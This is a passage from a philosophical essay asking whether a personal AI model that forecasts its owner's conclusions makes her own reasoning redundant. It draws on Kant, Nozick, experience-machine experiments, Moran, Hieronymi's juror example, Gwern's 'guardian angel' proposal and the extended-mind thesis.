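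He thinks striving play is no defect mainly because a game designer can shape obstacles to just fit the player's abilities, whereas the practical problems of daily life tend to be too hard, too dull or badly matched to whoever has to solve them. When the obstacles fit, the player's own decisions can have a kind of beauty. A chess move can be elegant to the person who finds it in a way that it isn't to someone who reads it off a screen. A striving player can also have a good reason to refuse help. If she plays every week against a friend of equal strength, studying the strategy guide would win her more games but spoil the evenings. Chess has survived the perfect-model test, or something close to it, since club players still play even though they all carry phones that can run a program far stronger than the world champion.

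Nguyen has extended the idea to judgments, which brings it closer to the voter's case. In "Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement" (2020) he considers why people insist on judging paintings and novels for themselves when critics are more reliable. If they only wanted correct judgments, they should defer. He argues that they do aim at correct judgments, but that most of the value lies in the looking, comparing and reconsidering they do in trying to reach them. On this view, someone who looks up the critical consensus gets the right answer but misses most of the value.

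Some private thinking is clearly valuable for its own sake. A man who spends his evenings wondering what ended the Bronze Age has lost nothing if a model could have told him. But the argument only applies when the thinker is free to give up the goal of finding the answer, and with many questions people aren't. A doctor who works out a dose from first principles for the satisfaction of it, when she could have looked it up, is treating her patient as a puzzle. A voter thinking about a tax is somewhere in between. Her vote will hardly ever decide anything, so perhaps she can reason for the sake of reasoning, but the finance minister who sets the rate has to try to get it right.

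The argument is also limited for people whose struggle was supposed to add something to the world. Eisenstein reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, has stopped taking graduate students. Tsimerman expects AI to be better than mathematicians within two years and does not want to start students on problems that it will solve before they can. A student could still solve such a problem unaided, and by Bradford's criteria the achievement would be as great as ever, but it would not be a discovery. People who reason about their own lives lose less because they were not trying to be first.

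### Authorship

Immanuel Kant made the best-known complaint about letting something else do one's thinking in his essay "What Is Enlightenment?" (1784). He wrote that it is comfortable to have "a book that understands for me", a pastor to act as one's conscience and a doctor to judge one's diet, since a person who can pay for these need not think. Kant called the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's direction "minority", likening it to the condition of a child with a guardian. He considered it a person's own fault when it comes from a lack of courage to use their understanding rather than a lack of understanding itself.

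An owner might reply that her personal model isn't someone else. Kant's book holds another man's understanding, but the model gives her the conclusions of her own. This is a better reply than any that Kant's contemporaries could have made about their pastors. Still, his complaint was about failing to use one's understanding, and she isn't using hers, however closely the output resembles what she would have produced with it. (Whether she could adopt the output without making up her own mind is a separate difficulty.)

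Part of Kant's argument no longer applies if the model is always right. He compared guardians to people who keep a child in a walking frame and warn it of the dangers of walking alone, though it would learn to walk after a few falls. That argument is about skill, and someone with a perfect frame for life might not need the skill. Kant also objected to letting a doctor judge one's diet, but most people now are content with this and do not feel like children for it. They might feel differently about a pastor who acts as their conscience. So even someone who shares Kant's ideal needs a way to tell which judgments people have to make for themselves.

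In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give its user any experience she wanted. She would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, convinced that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and took this as evidence against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain affect how well a person's life goes for her. He thought people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.

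Nozick then described a less famous device, the result machine, which produces in the world any result its user would have produced. The novel really exists and the friend really benefits, so nobody is deceived. He still thought something was missing. He was most disturbed that such machines would live people's lives for them.

A personal model is much more like the result machine than the experience machine. It produces the conclusion its owner would have reached, and if it is always right, that conclusion is true. But nearly all of the argument since 1974 has been about the experience machine, and not all of it has supported Nozick.

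#### De Brigard's experiments

In "If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?" (2010), Felipe De Brigard suggested that people refuse the experience machine because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) illustrates the bias with an experiment in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar and offered a free exchange. Only about 10% swapped. A person who turns down the machine keeps both her present life and reality, so her choice doesn't show which of the two she cares about.

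De Brigard separated them by reversing the choice. His participants were undergraduates with no previous exposure to philosophy, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. They read about a visitor who tells them that their brain has been in an experience machine all along because of a mistake. They can stay connected and forget his visit, or go back to their real life. In the group told nothing about that life, 54% chose to go back. In a second group, told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison in West Virginia, 13% chose to go back. In a third, told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, only 50% did.

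De Brigard reasoned that if people cared greatly about reality, many more would have chosen it, especially when it came with a fortune. *A Response to The Experience Machine* (Ross, 2022) describes a follow-up in which De Brigard added a warning that life outside was not at all like the life participants had known. This time 59% chose to stay in the machine, compared with 46% of those who had been told nothing about their real life. He concluded that people want to keep the life they have been experiencing, whether or not it is real.

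Each group had only about 24 students, as Weijers (2019) notes in *There's No Place Like Home*, so the difference between 54% and 50% is a single student. A rise from 46% to 59% in groups of that size could easily be chance. The prison result is solid but proves little, since people can value reality but value staying out of prison more. The Monaco result is more interesting, but Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that by making the machine the status quo, De Brigard replaced a bias in favour of reality with one in favour of the machine.

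Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he gave each student in four first-year classes one of seven versions of the story. Of the 79 students given Nozick's own version, 66 (84%) preferred reality. In the version meant to be least biased, students chose for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, and about 55% chose the machine.

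In later slides, Weijers attributes 16 percentage points of the roughly 40-point change to rewriting the story to remove distractions, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to splitting Boris's past evenly between machine and reality. The even split corrects most directly for a preference for the status quo, but it accounts for less than a third of the change. Boris's time in the machine had also been far more enjoyable than his time outside it, yet 45% of students still thought reality better for him, which suggests that they gave reality considerable weight.

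Rowland made this point experimentally by telling 81 people online that Boris would be equally happy either way. Seventy-three of them (90%) said he should choose the real life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* considers the study badly flawed because Rowland didn't let people answer that it makes no difference, which is the answer a hedonist would want to give. The complaint is fair but probably doesn't invalidate the result, since Rowland asked people to explain their answers and only one of the 73 said they would have chosen that option.

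De Brigard's experiments weaken Nozick's case but don't refute it. The common refusal to plug in is not proof that reality matters more than pleasure, since some of it is attachment to the familiar. Some of it may also be attachment to particular people. When Weijers put a cleaned-up version of Nozick's question to 140 Americans, 42% accepted the machine. When he told another 101 that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68% accepted. But when nothing else is at stake, most people still seem to prefer a life that is real.

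None of these experiments tested the result machine, and an owner who consults an accurate personal model is not living in an illusion, so the results don't directly show whether people value authorship. People who recoil from a personal model have always done their own reasoning, and they might just be attached to the arrangement they know. De Brigard's method could be adapted to test this by asking people to imagine someone who has had a perfectly reliable model since childhood, and to say whether she should have it switched off and reason for herself. If people would not start using a model themselves but thought she should keep hers, status quo bias would be a good explanation. If they thought she should have it switched off, Nozick's suspicion about machines that live our lives for us would have much better support than it has now.

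Even then, the analogy would exaggerate the loss, because the result machine acts for its user as well as deciding for her. The owner of a personal model chooses what to ask and must act on any advice she takes, for example by working night shifts if it recommends nursing.

### Which thinking has this value

Anyone who claims that thinking is valuable in itself has to say which kinds of thinking they mean, since hardly anyone misses long division. *How Do I Value This Thinking?* contrasts working out a tip, which most people would gladly skip, with deciding whether to stay friends with someone accused of a terrible crime. Most people would feel very uncomfortable letting a machine make the second decision, even if it always got it right.

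The three reasons for valuing the thinking itself apply poorly to arithmetic. A person needs to understand what division is for and roughly how large the answer should be, but she can know both without being able to carry out the procedure. The few people who enjoy mental arithmetic as a sport can still do it when they have calculators. Calculating that 391 divided by 17 is 23 doesn't make the answer hers in any interesting sense, because it is the same whoever works it out.

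A career choice is different. Suppose the model tells a woman of 22 that she should become a nurse, and that she would come to the same view after a year of thinking about it. She can act on that. But the hospital may close her ward ten years later, and she won't know what to look for next unless she understands whether she chose nursing for the patients or for the job security, although she could ask the model again. Few people would count the choice itself as an achievement, though they might count thirty years of being good at the job. Authorship matters far more, because the result is her own life and because she suffers most of the harm if she insists on deciding for herself and gets it wrong. Enoch's argument is weakest here, at least if she has no dependants.

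These considerations conflict most over moral convictions. Understanding matters more here than it does for a career, because a conviction has to guide her in situations nobody has described yet, and because people who suffer from it can fairly demand an explanation. Authorship matters too, if Kant was right about the pastor. But other people suffer from her moral mistakes, and that is when Enoch's duty to reduce the risk applies. If she has to act soon and someone else could be hurt, she should take the model's answer and do her thinking afterwards, but she has much less excuse for leaving the question to the model when she doesn't have to act yet.

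Even this scheme doesn't fully cover the case of the accused friend. If he found out that a model had decided whether his friend should stand by him, he would take little comfort in knowing that the decision was correct, or that she could explain it perfectly the next day. He would probably feel that she owed it to him to worry over the decision herself.

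## The argument that a forecast cannot make up someone's mind

The arguments so far have assumed that the owner of a personal model can adopt its answer as her own view whenever she likes. Some philosophers would say that she can't, however accurate the model is. The model answers the question "What will I conclude?", while someone making up her mind is asking "What should I conclude?" Facts about her, such as her habits, loyalties and record on similar matters, settle the first question, but she can settle the second only by considering the subject itself.

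Richard Moran develops this distinction in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), a book about self-knowledge. He calls a question about one's own mind theoretical if answering it means discovering something already true, and deliberative if answering it takes a decision or commitment. The same words can express either. "I don't know what I want" might come from someone with a wish she hasn't yet recognised, or from someone reading a menu. The person with the menu has no hidden preference to uncover, so she has to decide what she wants rather than study herself harder.

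Moran thinks the deliberative question has priority for beliefs too, although they look more like things to discover. In an example he takes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, a person who wants to know whether she thinks there will be a third world war has to consider the same armies and alliances as a person who wants to know whether there will be one. Moran calls this transparency, and treats it as a requirement of rationality that people sometimes fail to meet. A woman in therapy may accept, from her dreams and behaviour, that she feels abandoned by her dead father, yet when she thinks about him she may find no reason to say that he abandoned her. She knows about her feeling much as her analyst does. Moran argues that even if this knowledge became instant and never wrong, she would still be unable to speak for the feeling as her own. His argument therefore applies even to a perfect personal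 model.

He also contrasts other people's beliefs with one's own. If a friend who has just come indoors thinks it is raining, that is evidence of rain. A woman's own belief that it is raining doesn't give her evidence in the same way. If she is already sure, it adds nothing, and if she is unsure enough to need support, her belief is poor evidence for anybody. A forecast of what she will believe in two weeks falls between these cases, because the belief will be hers but she does not hold it yet.

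### Sartre's gambler

In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre describes a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop. When he looks back on his resolution, he finds only the memory of an idea and a feeling. He thought it was a real barrier between himself and the gambling tables, but now he sees that it will hold only if he decides again to stop.

Other people can sensibly treat the gambler's resolution to quit as a fact about him. His wife might plan the household budget around it. According to Moran, the gambler's mistake is to want to rely on it as she does, as if, once made, it would keep him from gambling by itself. But the resolution gives anyone a reason to expect him to stay away only while he stands by it, and he stands by it because of his reasons for quitting. If he looks to his own psychology instead of those reasons, he finds nothing there that will stop him from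 gambling.

A personal model trained on ten years of his diaries could make this worse. If it gave him a 95% chance of staying away, he might relax, which would remove the basis for the forecast. If it gave him a 70% chance of being back by Friday, he might decide to go tonight with a fixed sum, reasoning that he would slip anyway. Moran also describes this kind of bargaining. Each lapse is further evidence for the next prediction, so the man keeps predicting his lapses correctly and failing to keep his decisions. A model retrained every month would become more accurate as he gave up trying to stay away.

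The gambler would be no more honest if he ignored his record and claimed that the past didn't matter. Sartre calls both evasions "bad faith." The gambler has to take his weakness seriously without letting it determine his choice, and it is not obvious how he can do that.

### Promising against the odds

In *Evidence and Agency*, Marušić (2015) argues that if doing something difficult matters enough to a person, she can rationally believe that she will do it even when the evidence suggests she won't. The argument covers only what is up to her, so it doesn't license wishful thinking. In the 3:AM interview *evidence agency and bad faith*, he distinguishes promising the difficult from promising the impossible, because what is impossible isn't up to anyone.

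In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler describe a woman who wants to run a marathon that assigns places by lottery. She has an 80% chance of getting a place. If she gets one, and nothing outside her control prevents her from running, there is also an 80% chance that she will run. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both, but she can't treat them alike. She can sensibly plan to run if she gets a place, but she can't make that plan depend on whether she will run, because "I'll run if I run" is not a plan.

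She can't ignore the second 80% either. It is evidence that the race is hard, so she might join a training group, or spend the week beforehand watching *Chariots of Fire*. But according to Marušić and Schwenkler, she shouldn't turn her decision into an estimate. If she did, she would have to say, "I will run the marathon, though there's a 20% chance that I won't." They accept that the evidence of difficulty is strong enough to keep her from knowing that she will run, so she can only decide to run and be ready to stick to her decision.

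Marušić and Schwenkler argue persuasively that the risk of giving up is different from the risk of bad luck. Their view that a person should never estimate her own risk of giving up is harder to accept, because other people may depend on her. A woman who has dropped out of four marathons and asks a charity to sponsor a fifth should tell the charity about her record as well as promise to finish. She can do both without deciding to drop out, so perhaps estimating and deciding are less opposed than they suppose.

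### Whether a deliberator can put odds on her own choice

Some decision theorists go further and hold that a person who is choosing between options should not assign probabilities to which one she will choose. The best-known defenders of this thesis are Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, and its slogan is "deliberation crowds out prediction".

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that a person who is choosing must regard every option as a serious possibility, so she can't be certain that she will reject any of them. The strong thesis is that she should not assign probabilities to her options at all. Levi uses a bet to argue from the weak thesis to the strong one.

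Suppose a man is choosing between jobs in Leeds and Hull, and prefers Leeds. Someone offers him a ticket that pays £100 if he takes the Leeds job. If the ticket costs £90, he can buy it, take the job he wanted anyway and gain £10. If it costs £99, he still gains £1. He should therefore be willing to pay any price below £100, which implies a probability of 1 if his betting odds measure his degree of belief. But if he is certain that he will go to Leeds, then by the weak thesis Hull was never an option, and he has no choice left for a theory of rational choice to guide. Levi avoids this result by denying that the man should have a probability for his own choice. He does not claim that having one would be incoherent, only that it would be useless if it plays no part in calculating what the options are worth, and Spohn agrees.

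In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Wlodek Rabinowicz replied to an earlier version of the argument by pointing out that the man might buy the ticket and then fail to take the job. If the man has any doubt that he will take it, he would be foolish to pay £99. Levi answers that if the man doubts he would carry out the choice, buying the ticket and taking the job is not one of his options. This answer saves the argument but narrows it considerably, because people often doubt that they will follow through. The gambler and the marathon runner both lack the control that Levi assumes.

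Other philosophers reject the thesis. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, lists James Joyce and Alan Hájek among those who think that people can assign probabilities to their own live options. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Hájek gives several cases in which it seems strange to deny this. In one, he is deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he chooses Iraq. If he can't put a probability on choosing Iraq, he can't put one on her worrying either. In another, he studies the choices facing an unidentified person, estimates what that person will do, and then learns that he is that person. It would be odd if he then had to give up his estimate. He also asks why onlookers should be allowed to predict his choice when he isn't, since he usually has better evidence about it than they do.

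Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think such gaps are common and harmless. They imagine Miss Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, found new evidence during the meal, and is now pacing the garden, thinking it over. Reporting her as 75% confident would be misleading, because she is between opinions, like a satnav recalculating a route. The old figure still exists as a record, and whether to keep calling it her degree of belief is partly a matter of terminology. They see deliberating about what to do as another case of updating.

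This seems about right, and it means the dispute matters less for owners of personal models than it first appears to. An owner who asks for a forecast of her choice will have a number whether or not she should form one herself, so the important question is whether she may use it. This is closer to the thesis as Katia Vavova (2016) states it in her reply to Hájek, which bans taking predictions about one's own choice into account while making it.

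Liu and Price give an example that bears on this, although they do not have personal models in mind. A tennis player challenges a line call, and everyone waits for Hawk-Eye, the camera system that gives the final ruling. Meanwhile, someone could ask Siri, Apple's voice assistant. If the rules let Siri's answer replace Hawk-Eye's, Siri would make Hawk-Eye redundant in that case. If Siri only predicts Hawk-Eye's ruling, everyone still has to wait. By the same reasoning, a personal model that predicts its owner's conclusion has not reached it for her. But the ball landed in or out before either system answered. If Siri agreed with Hawk-Eye 99 times in 100, its answer would be good evidence of where the ball landed, even with no authority over the score.

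### The juror

An AI model trained on a juror's thinking correctly predicts that she will vote to acquit in a burglary trial. She has not yet thought much about the evidence when another juror asks why she favours acquittal.

She could answer that her model is very accurate and predicts she will end up there. That would explain why she expects to vote that way, but he wanted to know what was wrong with the prosecution's case. Hieronymi (2008), in *Responsibility for Believing*, explains why he is entitled to ask. To believe something is to have settled for oneself whether it is true, so others can ask a believer for her reasons, meaning what she takes to count in favour of its truth. Hieronymi calls this being answerable for a belief. A person is answerable even if she has no reasons, just as "How much money is in your pocket?" is a fair question to someone whose pocket is empty.

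Suppose that with more thought the juror would have noticed that the only witness identified the defendant under a street lamp that, according to the council's records, was broken that night. If she knew this, she could give it as her answer, and she could respond when the other juror pointed out that a shop window had lit the pavement. With only the forecast, she can't tell whether the shop window matters, because she doesn't know what she would have doubted.

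Hieronymi's account also implies that the juror cannot conclude that the case is unproved just because she expects to end up believing so and would save time by believing it now. Saving time is a reason to want the belief, but it has no bearing on whether the prosecution has proved its case, and according to Hieronymi, nobody can settle a question on grounds like that. A person can cause herself to have a belief for practical reasons, for example by taking a pill that makes her forget a friend's betrayal, but causing a belief is different from concluding that it is true. If the redundancy argument offered only convenience as a reason for adopting a forecast, it would fail for the same reason.

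### A forecast as evidence

The argument can appeal to more than convenience, because a forecast of someone's judgment may also be indirect evidence about the question she is judging. When a fingerprint examiner says that two prints match, jurors who cannot compare them reason that she is usually right, so the prints probably match. If the juror's own careful judgments are usually right too, the fact that she would judge the case unproved is a reason to think that it is. Moran's view allows this. He denies that a person can use her present belief as evidence, but a belief she has yet to form is more like another person's. She would be considering the forecast as evidence about the case, as transparency requires. The reflection principle relies on the same connection between what a person will believe and what is likely to be true.

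Two conditions have to hold. Her considered judgment must be reliable, and the model must track it. Some invented figures show how they combine. Suppose she starts evenly divided on whether the prosecution has proved its case, her considered verdicts are right 80% of the time, and the model matches them 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Its forecast then points to the correct verdict when both are right or when the model mismatches a mistake of hers:

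0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A forecast of acquittal should therefore move her from 50% to 74% confident that acquittal is correct, if both kinds of error are equally likely. A perfect model would move her to 80%. If her considered verdicts were right only half the time, even a perfect model would leave her at 50%, because her verdict would be no evidence of which verdict is correct. The forecast must also be of her considered verdict, not of a vote she will cast because the other eleven jurors are tired and want to finish.

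The 74% might be enough for her to acquit, since it leaves her far from sure that the prosecution has proved its case. If the model had forecast a guilty verdict, 74% would not be enough for her to convict, because a 26% chance that the case is unproved is surely a reasonable doubt.

The juror can now give her colleague a better answer: "I can't tell you the reason yet, but when I come round to a view like this there usually is one." Hieronymi accepts that "there must be a reason" is an adequate answer in some contexts. It might be enough when choosing a restaurant, but jurors are there partly to test one another's reasons.

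The comparison with the fingerprint examiner also fails here. If the defence doubts the examiner, it can ask her which ridges she compared, but there may be nobody who has done the thinking behind the forecast. The juror hasn't yet noticed the broken lamp, and if the forecast persuades her to stop deliberating, she never will. The model could predict what her reason would have been, but she would still have to deliberate to judge whether it was a good one.

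If she works through the evidence and finds the lamp, she shouldn't count the forecast as separate evidence, because it was evidence only because she was likely to find something like the lamp. The forecast still has some value as a check on her reasoning. Similarly, Marušić and Schwenkler say that someone who has correctly done a long calculation by hand should still be less sure of the result if she learns that she often makes mistakes.

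Moran and Hieronymi are right that a forecast can't make up the juror's mind, because she has to judge how much it is worth and commit herself to a conclusion. But she might do that in a minute, so their argument doesn't refute the defenders of redundancy, who claimed only that she could skip the long reasoning beforehand. The defenders are probably right about factual questions where nobody will ask her to justify her answer, such as which of two trains is likelier to run late.

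They are less convincing when she is deciding what to commit herself to. Wittgenstein remarked that people say "I hope you'll come", not "I believe I hope you'll come". Discussing this remark, Moran observes that the second sentence would be no more welcoming if the speaker were completely certain of it. A woman whose boyfriend proposes to her could learn something from a forecast that she would accept after a month's thought. It might even be good evidence that she would be happy with him. But if she answers that her model puts the chance at 94%, she has neither accepted nor refused.

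## The argument that a personal model extends its owner's reasoning

Many people who build personal models hope that a model could do the thinking its owner would have done with more time, leaving her free for questions it can't answer yet. This is different from having the model answer a marriage proposal, which only she can do. On this view, a personal model is like a very large drawing office whose staff all share the architect's taste. The office lets her design more buildings than she could alone, without making her redundant.

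Gwern, an independent writer, makes the fullest case for this in his essay on "guardian angels", which he worked on from December 2025 to June 2026. A guardian angel is a personal model that imitates its owner's personality, values and preferences, and directs other AI programs on her behalf. The owner decides what is worth doing, like the board of a company whose employees are all AI. Gwern has founded a company to build guardian angels, so he has an interest in the idea, but he rates his confidence in the essay only as "possible".

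### How a guardian angel would learn

Gwern wants a language model that never stops learning, whereas most stop once their developer finishes training them. The software keeps a log of the owner's messages, the commands she types, the documents she reads and her answers to questions, and never changes or deletes an entry. It trains the model on each new entry, a technique known as dynamic evaluation. To get past the memorising that limits ordinary fine-tuning, the model also writes and trains on notes on what old entries reveal about the owner. Learning new material can make a model lose old abilities, so the software keeps mixing a little general text into the training.

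Several copies of the model, each trained slightly differently, run side by side. Suppose the owner's brother emails to ask for a loan of £5,000. If three copies estimate the chance that she would agree at 92%, 90% and 94%, the system can draft a friendly yes. If they estimate it at 90%, 60% and 15%, her past writing doesn't show clearly what she would decide, so the system asks her. She might answer that she would lend him the money for a car but not for his restaurant. The system adds her answer to the log and trains every copy on it, so it should not need to ask about the restaurant again.

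Software can learn about a person with far fewer questions if it chooses them well. Suppose it needs to find the highest monthly rent she would pay, which could be any of 1,024 amounts a pound apart. It would need ten yes-or-no questions if each one halved the range, but about 1,500 on average if it asked about amounts picked at random. Most preferences are less simple than a maximum rent, and people give different answers on different days, so no actual system would do this well. But the example shows why Gwern thinks recording someone's daily life is an inefficient way to learn about them. Most days are alike, and people seldom face the unusual choices that would reveal what they care about.

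The weak point is using disagreement between the copies to measure uncertainty, because they all start from the same model and train on the same log, so they can be wrong together. If the owner has argued for ten years that nobody should lend to relatives, and changed her mind last week without writing anything down, all three copies will confidently predict a refusal and she will never see the question. Asking her now and then about matters on which the copies agree would catch some of these errors, but it would also send her many unnecessary questions, which Gwern counts as failures of the system. A commenter on Gwern's essay points out that without a good measure of the model's confidence, its owner has to check everything of even moderate importance and saves very little time.

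The arrangement would also be expensive. Training a model on a piece of text as well as running it at least triples the cost, because training takes about twice as much computing as running. Three copies would cost about nine times as much as one ordinary model, though Gwern says more than six. He thinks designers should plan for a price above $1,000 a month and expect it to fall.

### What the owner would do all day

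Gwern writes less than one good essay a month and wants to become a hundred times as productive without losing quality. He would then publish one to three worthwhile essays a day, with a personal model writing almost all of the text. At three essays per eight-hour day, he would have 160 minutes to read, criticise and spot-check each one. He would consider it a promising sign if he could type a single sentence, such as "Why pay toilets are not a public good", and get back an essay he could publish without heavy revision.

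At first the system would ask its owner many questions, but as it learns, it should need to ask only a few hard ones a day for the same amount of work. The owner doesn't want the number to reach zero, because he would distrust a system that never asked.

He says a guardian angel must never compromise on three principles. It must amplify its owner instead of replacing her, nobody else may use it to steer her, and it should help her become more fully herself. In his view, a model that imitates an average, half-formed set of preferences isn't good enough, so the owner should spend the rest of the day developing her ideals, morals and personality so that the model has something worth learning.

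In summer 2026 Gwern was planning to build a prototype by fine-tuning an existing model of under 100 billion parameters on about a gigabyte of his own text, including more than a million chat messages. He intended to test how well it predicted recent comments left out of the training. This is a fair test, though it rewards matching his wording as well as his opinions. Gwern reported no results from the prototype in his forum comments up to September 2026, so the hundredfold gain is still unproven.

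### Imitation and improvement

A perfect imitation of Gwern would write his essays faster but would not write any that were beyond him. He wants a guardian angel to go further and produce what its owner would have produced "but with higher quality". One commenter on his essay objects that this phrase hides nearly all of the difficulty. Another commenter thinks that training a model only to imitate its owner works against amplification, because people and models help each other most where they differ.

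The best reply is that extra work can improve quality. Gwern once thought of a writing exercise that would explain reinforcement learning to children, but he lacked the patience to carry it out, and chatbots could do it for him. Similarly, a model that reads forty studies where its owner would have read four may reach a conclusion that is better by her own standards, and she can look at what it read. Extra work helps less if her standards are the problem. If she trusts any well-written study, she will be misled by more of them when the model reads forty.

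It is also unclear which of the owner's preferences the model should act on. A commenter on Gwern's essay imagines a woman addicted to sports betting. Her model could find her better odds or help her stop, and her log would contain support for both. The same commenter describes someone slowly losing their faith, who wants help keeping it in January and help leaving it in June. A model that accurately imitated this person in January would produce arguments for staying, and might delay a change they would later be glad of.

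### Asking instead of answering

A model with detailed knowledge of its owner could use it to choose questions for her and leave the conclusions to her. Gwern already does something like this with ordinary chatbots. His "interview prompt" tells the model to analyse an essay or interview, think of many questions for its subject, write several possible answers to each, and only then pick the most interesting question to ask. The possible answers help show which questions have answers the model can't predict. He has used the method repeatedly to expand his memories of high school, and often needs a break after answering. This is only one enthusiast's report, but the model in it gives its user more thinking to do.

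Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note presented as rough, develops a similar idea called "reflection scaffolding". The user talks or writes about a hard decision, such as whether to leave a partner or take a job in another city. The software learns about her from her journals, voice notes and calendar, but it works mostly in the background and lets her do most of the talking. It might ask whether she wants the job or thinks she ought to want it, push back where she seems wrong, and suggest a small experiment, such as a week in the new city, with a date to discuss how it went.

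Forethought also uses the name "guardian angels", but for software that warns its user instead of imitating her. If she is about to send an angry email at midnight, it might suggest waiting until morning. It aims to help her do what she will later endorse, which at least gives the betting addict's software a way to choose. This standard is imperfect, because people sometimes come to endorse whatever they were nudged into. Forethought also thinks the people who would gain most from reflection aids may be the least likely to use them, since they have to be open to changing before they start.

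The redundancy argument has little force against software of this kind, because the software doesn't give its owner a conclusion in advance. She still has to reach one herself, and she may do more work than she would have alone.

Kirchner's experience also suggests that a personal model might be more useful as an aid than as a substitute. He built his first version, #IAN, during a two-week holiday, after Holden Karnofsky invited readers to imagine how much more they could get done with a digital copy of themselves. He also cited the investor Balaji Srinivasan's suggestion that the biggest obstacle to productivity might be the human in the loop. #IAN never came close to replacing him, but its successor is good at helping him remember and find what he has already thought.

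### Whether the model is part of its owner's mind

If a personal model were literally part of its owner's mind, its reasoning would be hers, and it could hardly make her reasoning redundant. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers give the best-known argument that a tool can be part of someone's mind. They describe Inga, who hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook. He also hears about the exhibition, looks up the address and sets off. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she searched her memory, because his notebook plays the same role as her memory.

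They do not think that people believe everything they could look up. Otto's notebook qualifies because it meets these conditions:

- he uses it constantly, and seldom acts without consulting it when it is relevant
- he can get at the information easily
- he accepts what he finds there automatically
- he consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did

A model could meet the condition of constant use if it runs all day on its owner's phone, but not if she opens it only twice a year. The model is easy to access while the service is working, but she could lose access if the company raises its price or closes, which is not a danger with a notebook. It would also be odd to count #IAN as part of Kirchner's mind, because that would mean he lost part of his mind when he stopped paying for it.

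Automatic acceptance is harder to reconcile with sensible use. An owner who spends 160 minutes checking an essay is not accepting it automatically, and with today's models she would be foolish to. If she later stops checking because she has found the model reliable, it becomes more like Otto's notebook, so by this test it comes closest to being part of her mind when she pays least attention to what it does.

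The requirement of past endorsement excludes the outputs that could make her reasoning redundant. She endorsed what she wrote about inheritance tax in 2019, so the model meets the requirement when it repeats that, but she can't have endorsed what it extrapolates about a tax she has never considered. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this condition was necessary, since a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering. But dropping it would surely give a woman who trusts her model too many beliefs, because she would already believe whatever it would output on any subject, including thousands of conclusions she has never seen.

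Another of Clark and Chalmers's arguments is more helpful here because it is about thinking instead of belief. In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling shapes together. Clark and Chalmers report that turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. So players turn shapes on the screen to find out where they fit, and Clark and Chalmers count this as part of the players' thinking. A woman who argues with her model for an hour, answers its questions and rejects two of its drafts could likewise count the exchange as part of her thinking. She could not if she had only asked for the conclusion and read it, just as someone who watches another person play Tetris has not worked out where the shapes go.

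In "Extending Minds with Generative AI" (2025), Clark argues that people have always built thinking systems out of brains and tools, and that fears about AI resemble Plato's worry that writing would weaken memory. He cites research on professional Go players, whose moves became better and more original after programs appeared that could beat any human. He thinks people will have to learn when to trust AI systems, a more cautious standard than Otto's automatic acceptance.

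The Go result supports the hope that AI can extend human thought, but it is harder to reconcile with the case for personal models. Players learned so much from the programs because the programs did not imitate them and played moves that no professional would have considered. A program trained to play just like its owner would have been a convenient opponent, but the owner would probably have learned little from it.

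### The slow human step

Gwern himself supplies a reason to doubt that the partnership would last. Amdahl's law is a rule from computer engineering about processes in which only some of the steps can go faster. If a person must still spend a share h of the original time on a job, and a machine does the rest k times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Suppose review takes 10% of the time the job used to take. A machine that does the rest ten times as fast makes the whole job about 5.3 times as fast, and one that does it a thousand times as fast makes the whole job about 9.9 times as fast. No machine can make the job more than ten times as fast while the person is still reviewing.

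A hundredfold gain therefore leaves the owner at most 1% of the original time. If an essay now takes Gwern a month of eight-hour days with no days off, or 248 hours, 160 minutes is about 1.1% of that. Reading alone would fill his working day even if the model wrote each essay instantly, so he could speed up only by reading less. A rival who published without reading would not have this limit. Gwern makes this argument against chatbots, saying that a programmer who reviews the work of ten AI agents will never be as valuable as ten thousand agents that work without him. The argument also applies to guardian angels, but later. He seems to accept this, since he claims only that a hundredfold gain might be enough to keep up for a while.

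The AI company Thinking Machines is more confident that people will remain useful. Its statement *The Future Worth Building Is Human* accepts that AI can advance quickly on its own in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and nothing relevant is hidden, but argues that most work is different. A shopkeeper who rearranges her shelves has several goals at once and uses knowledge that she gained from her customers, has never written down and will revise next week. A company that removed her to save time would lose that knowledge. The statement also mentions Toyota, which put expert craftsmen back on its production lines in 2014 because people who teach a machine must first have the skill themselves. Thinking Machines sells tools for customising models, so it has a commercial reason to hold this view, but the argument is good. It supports keeping the shopkeeper in the shop more than it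 supports sending her a few questions a day, since she learns what she knows by working there.

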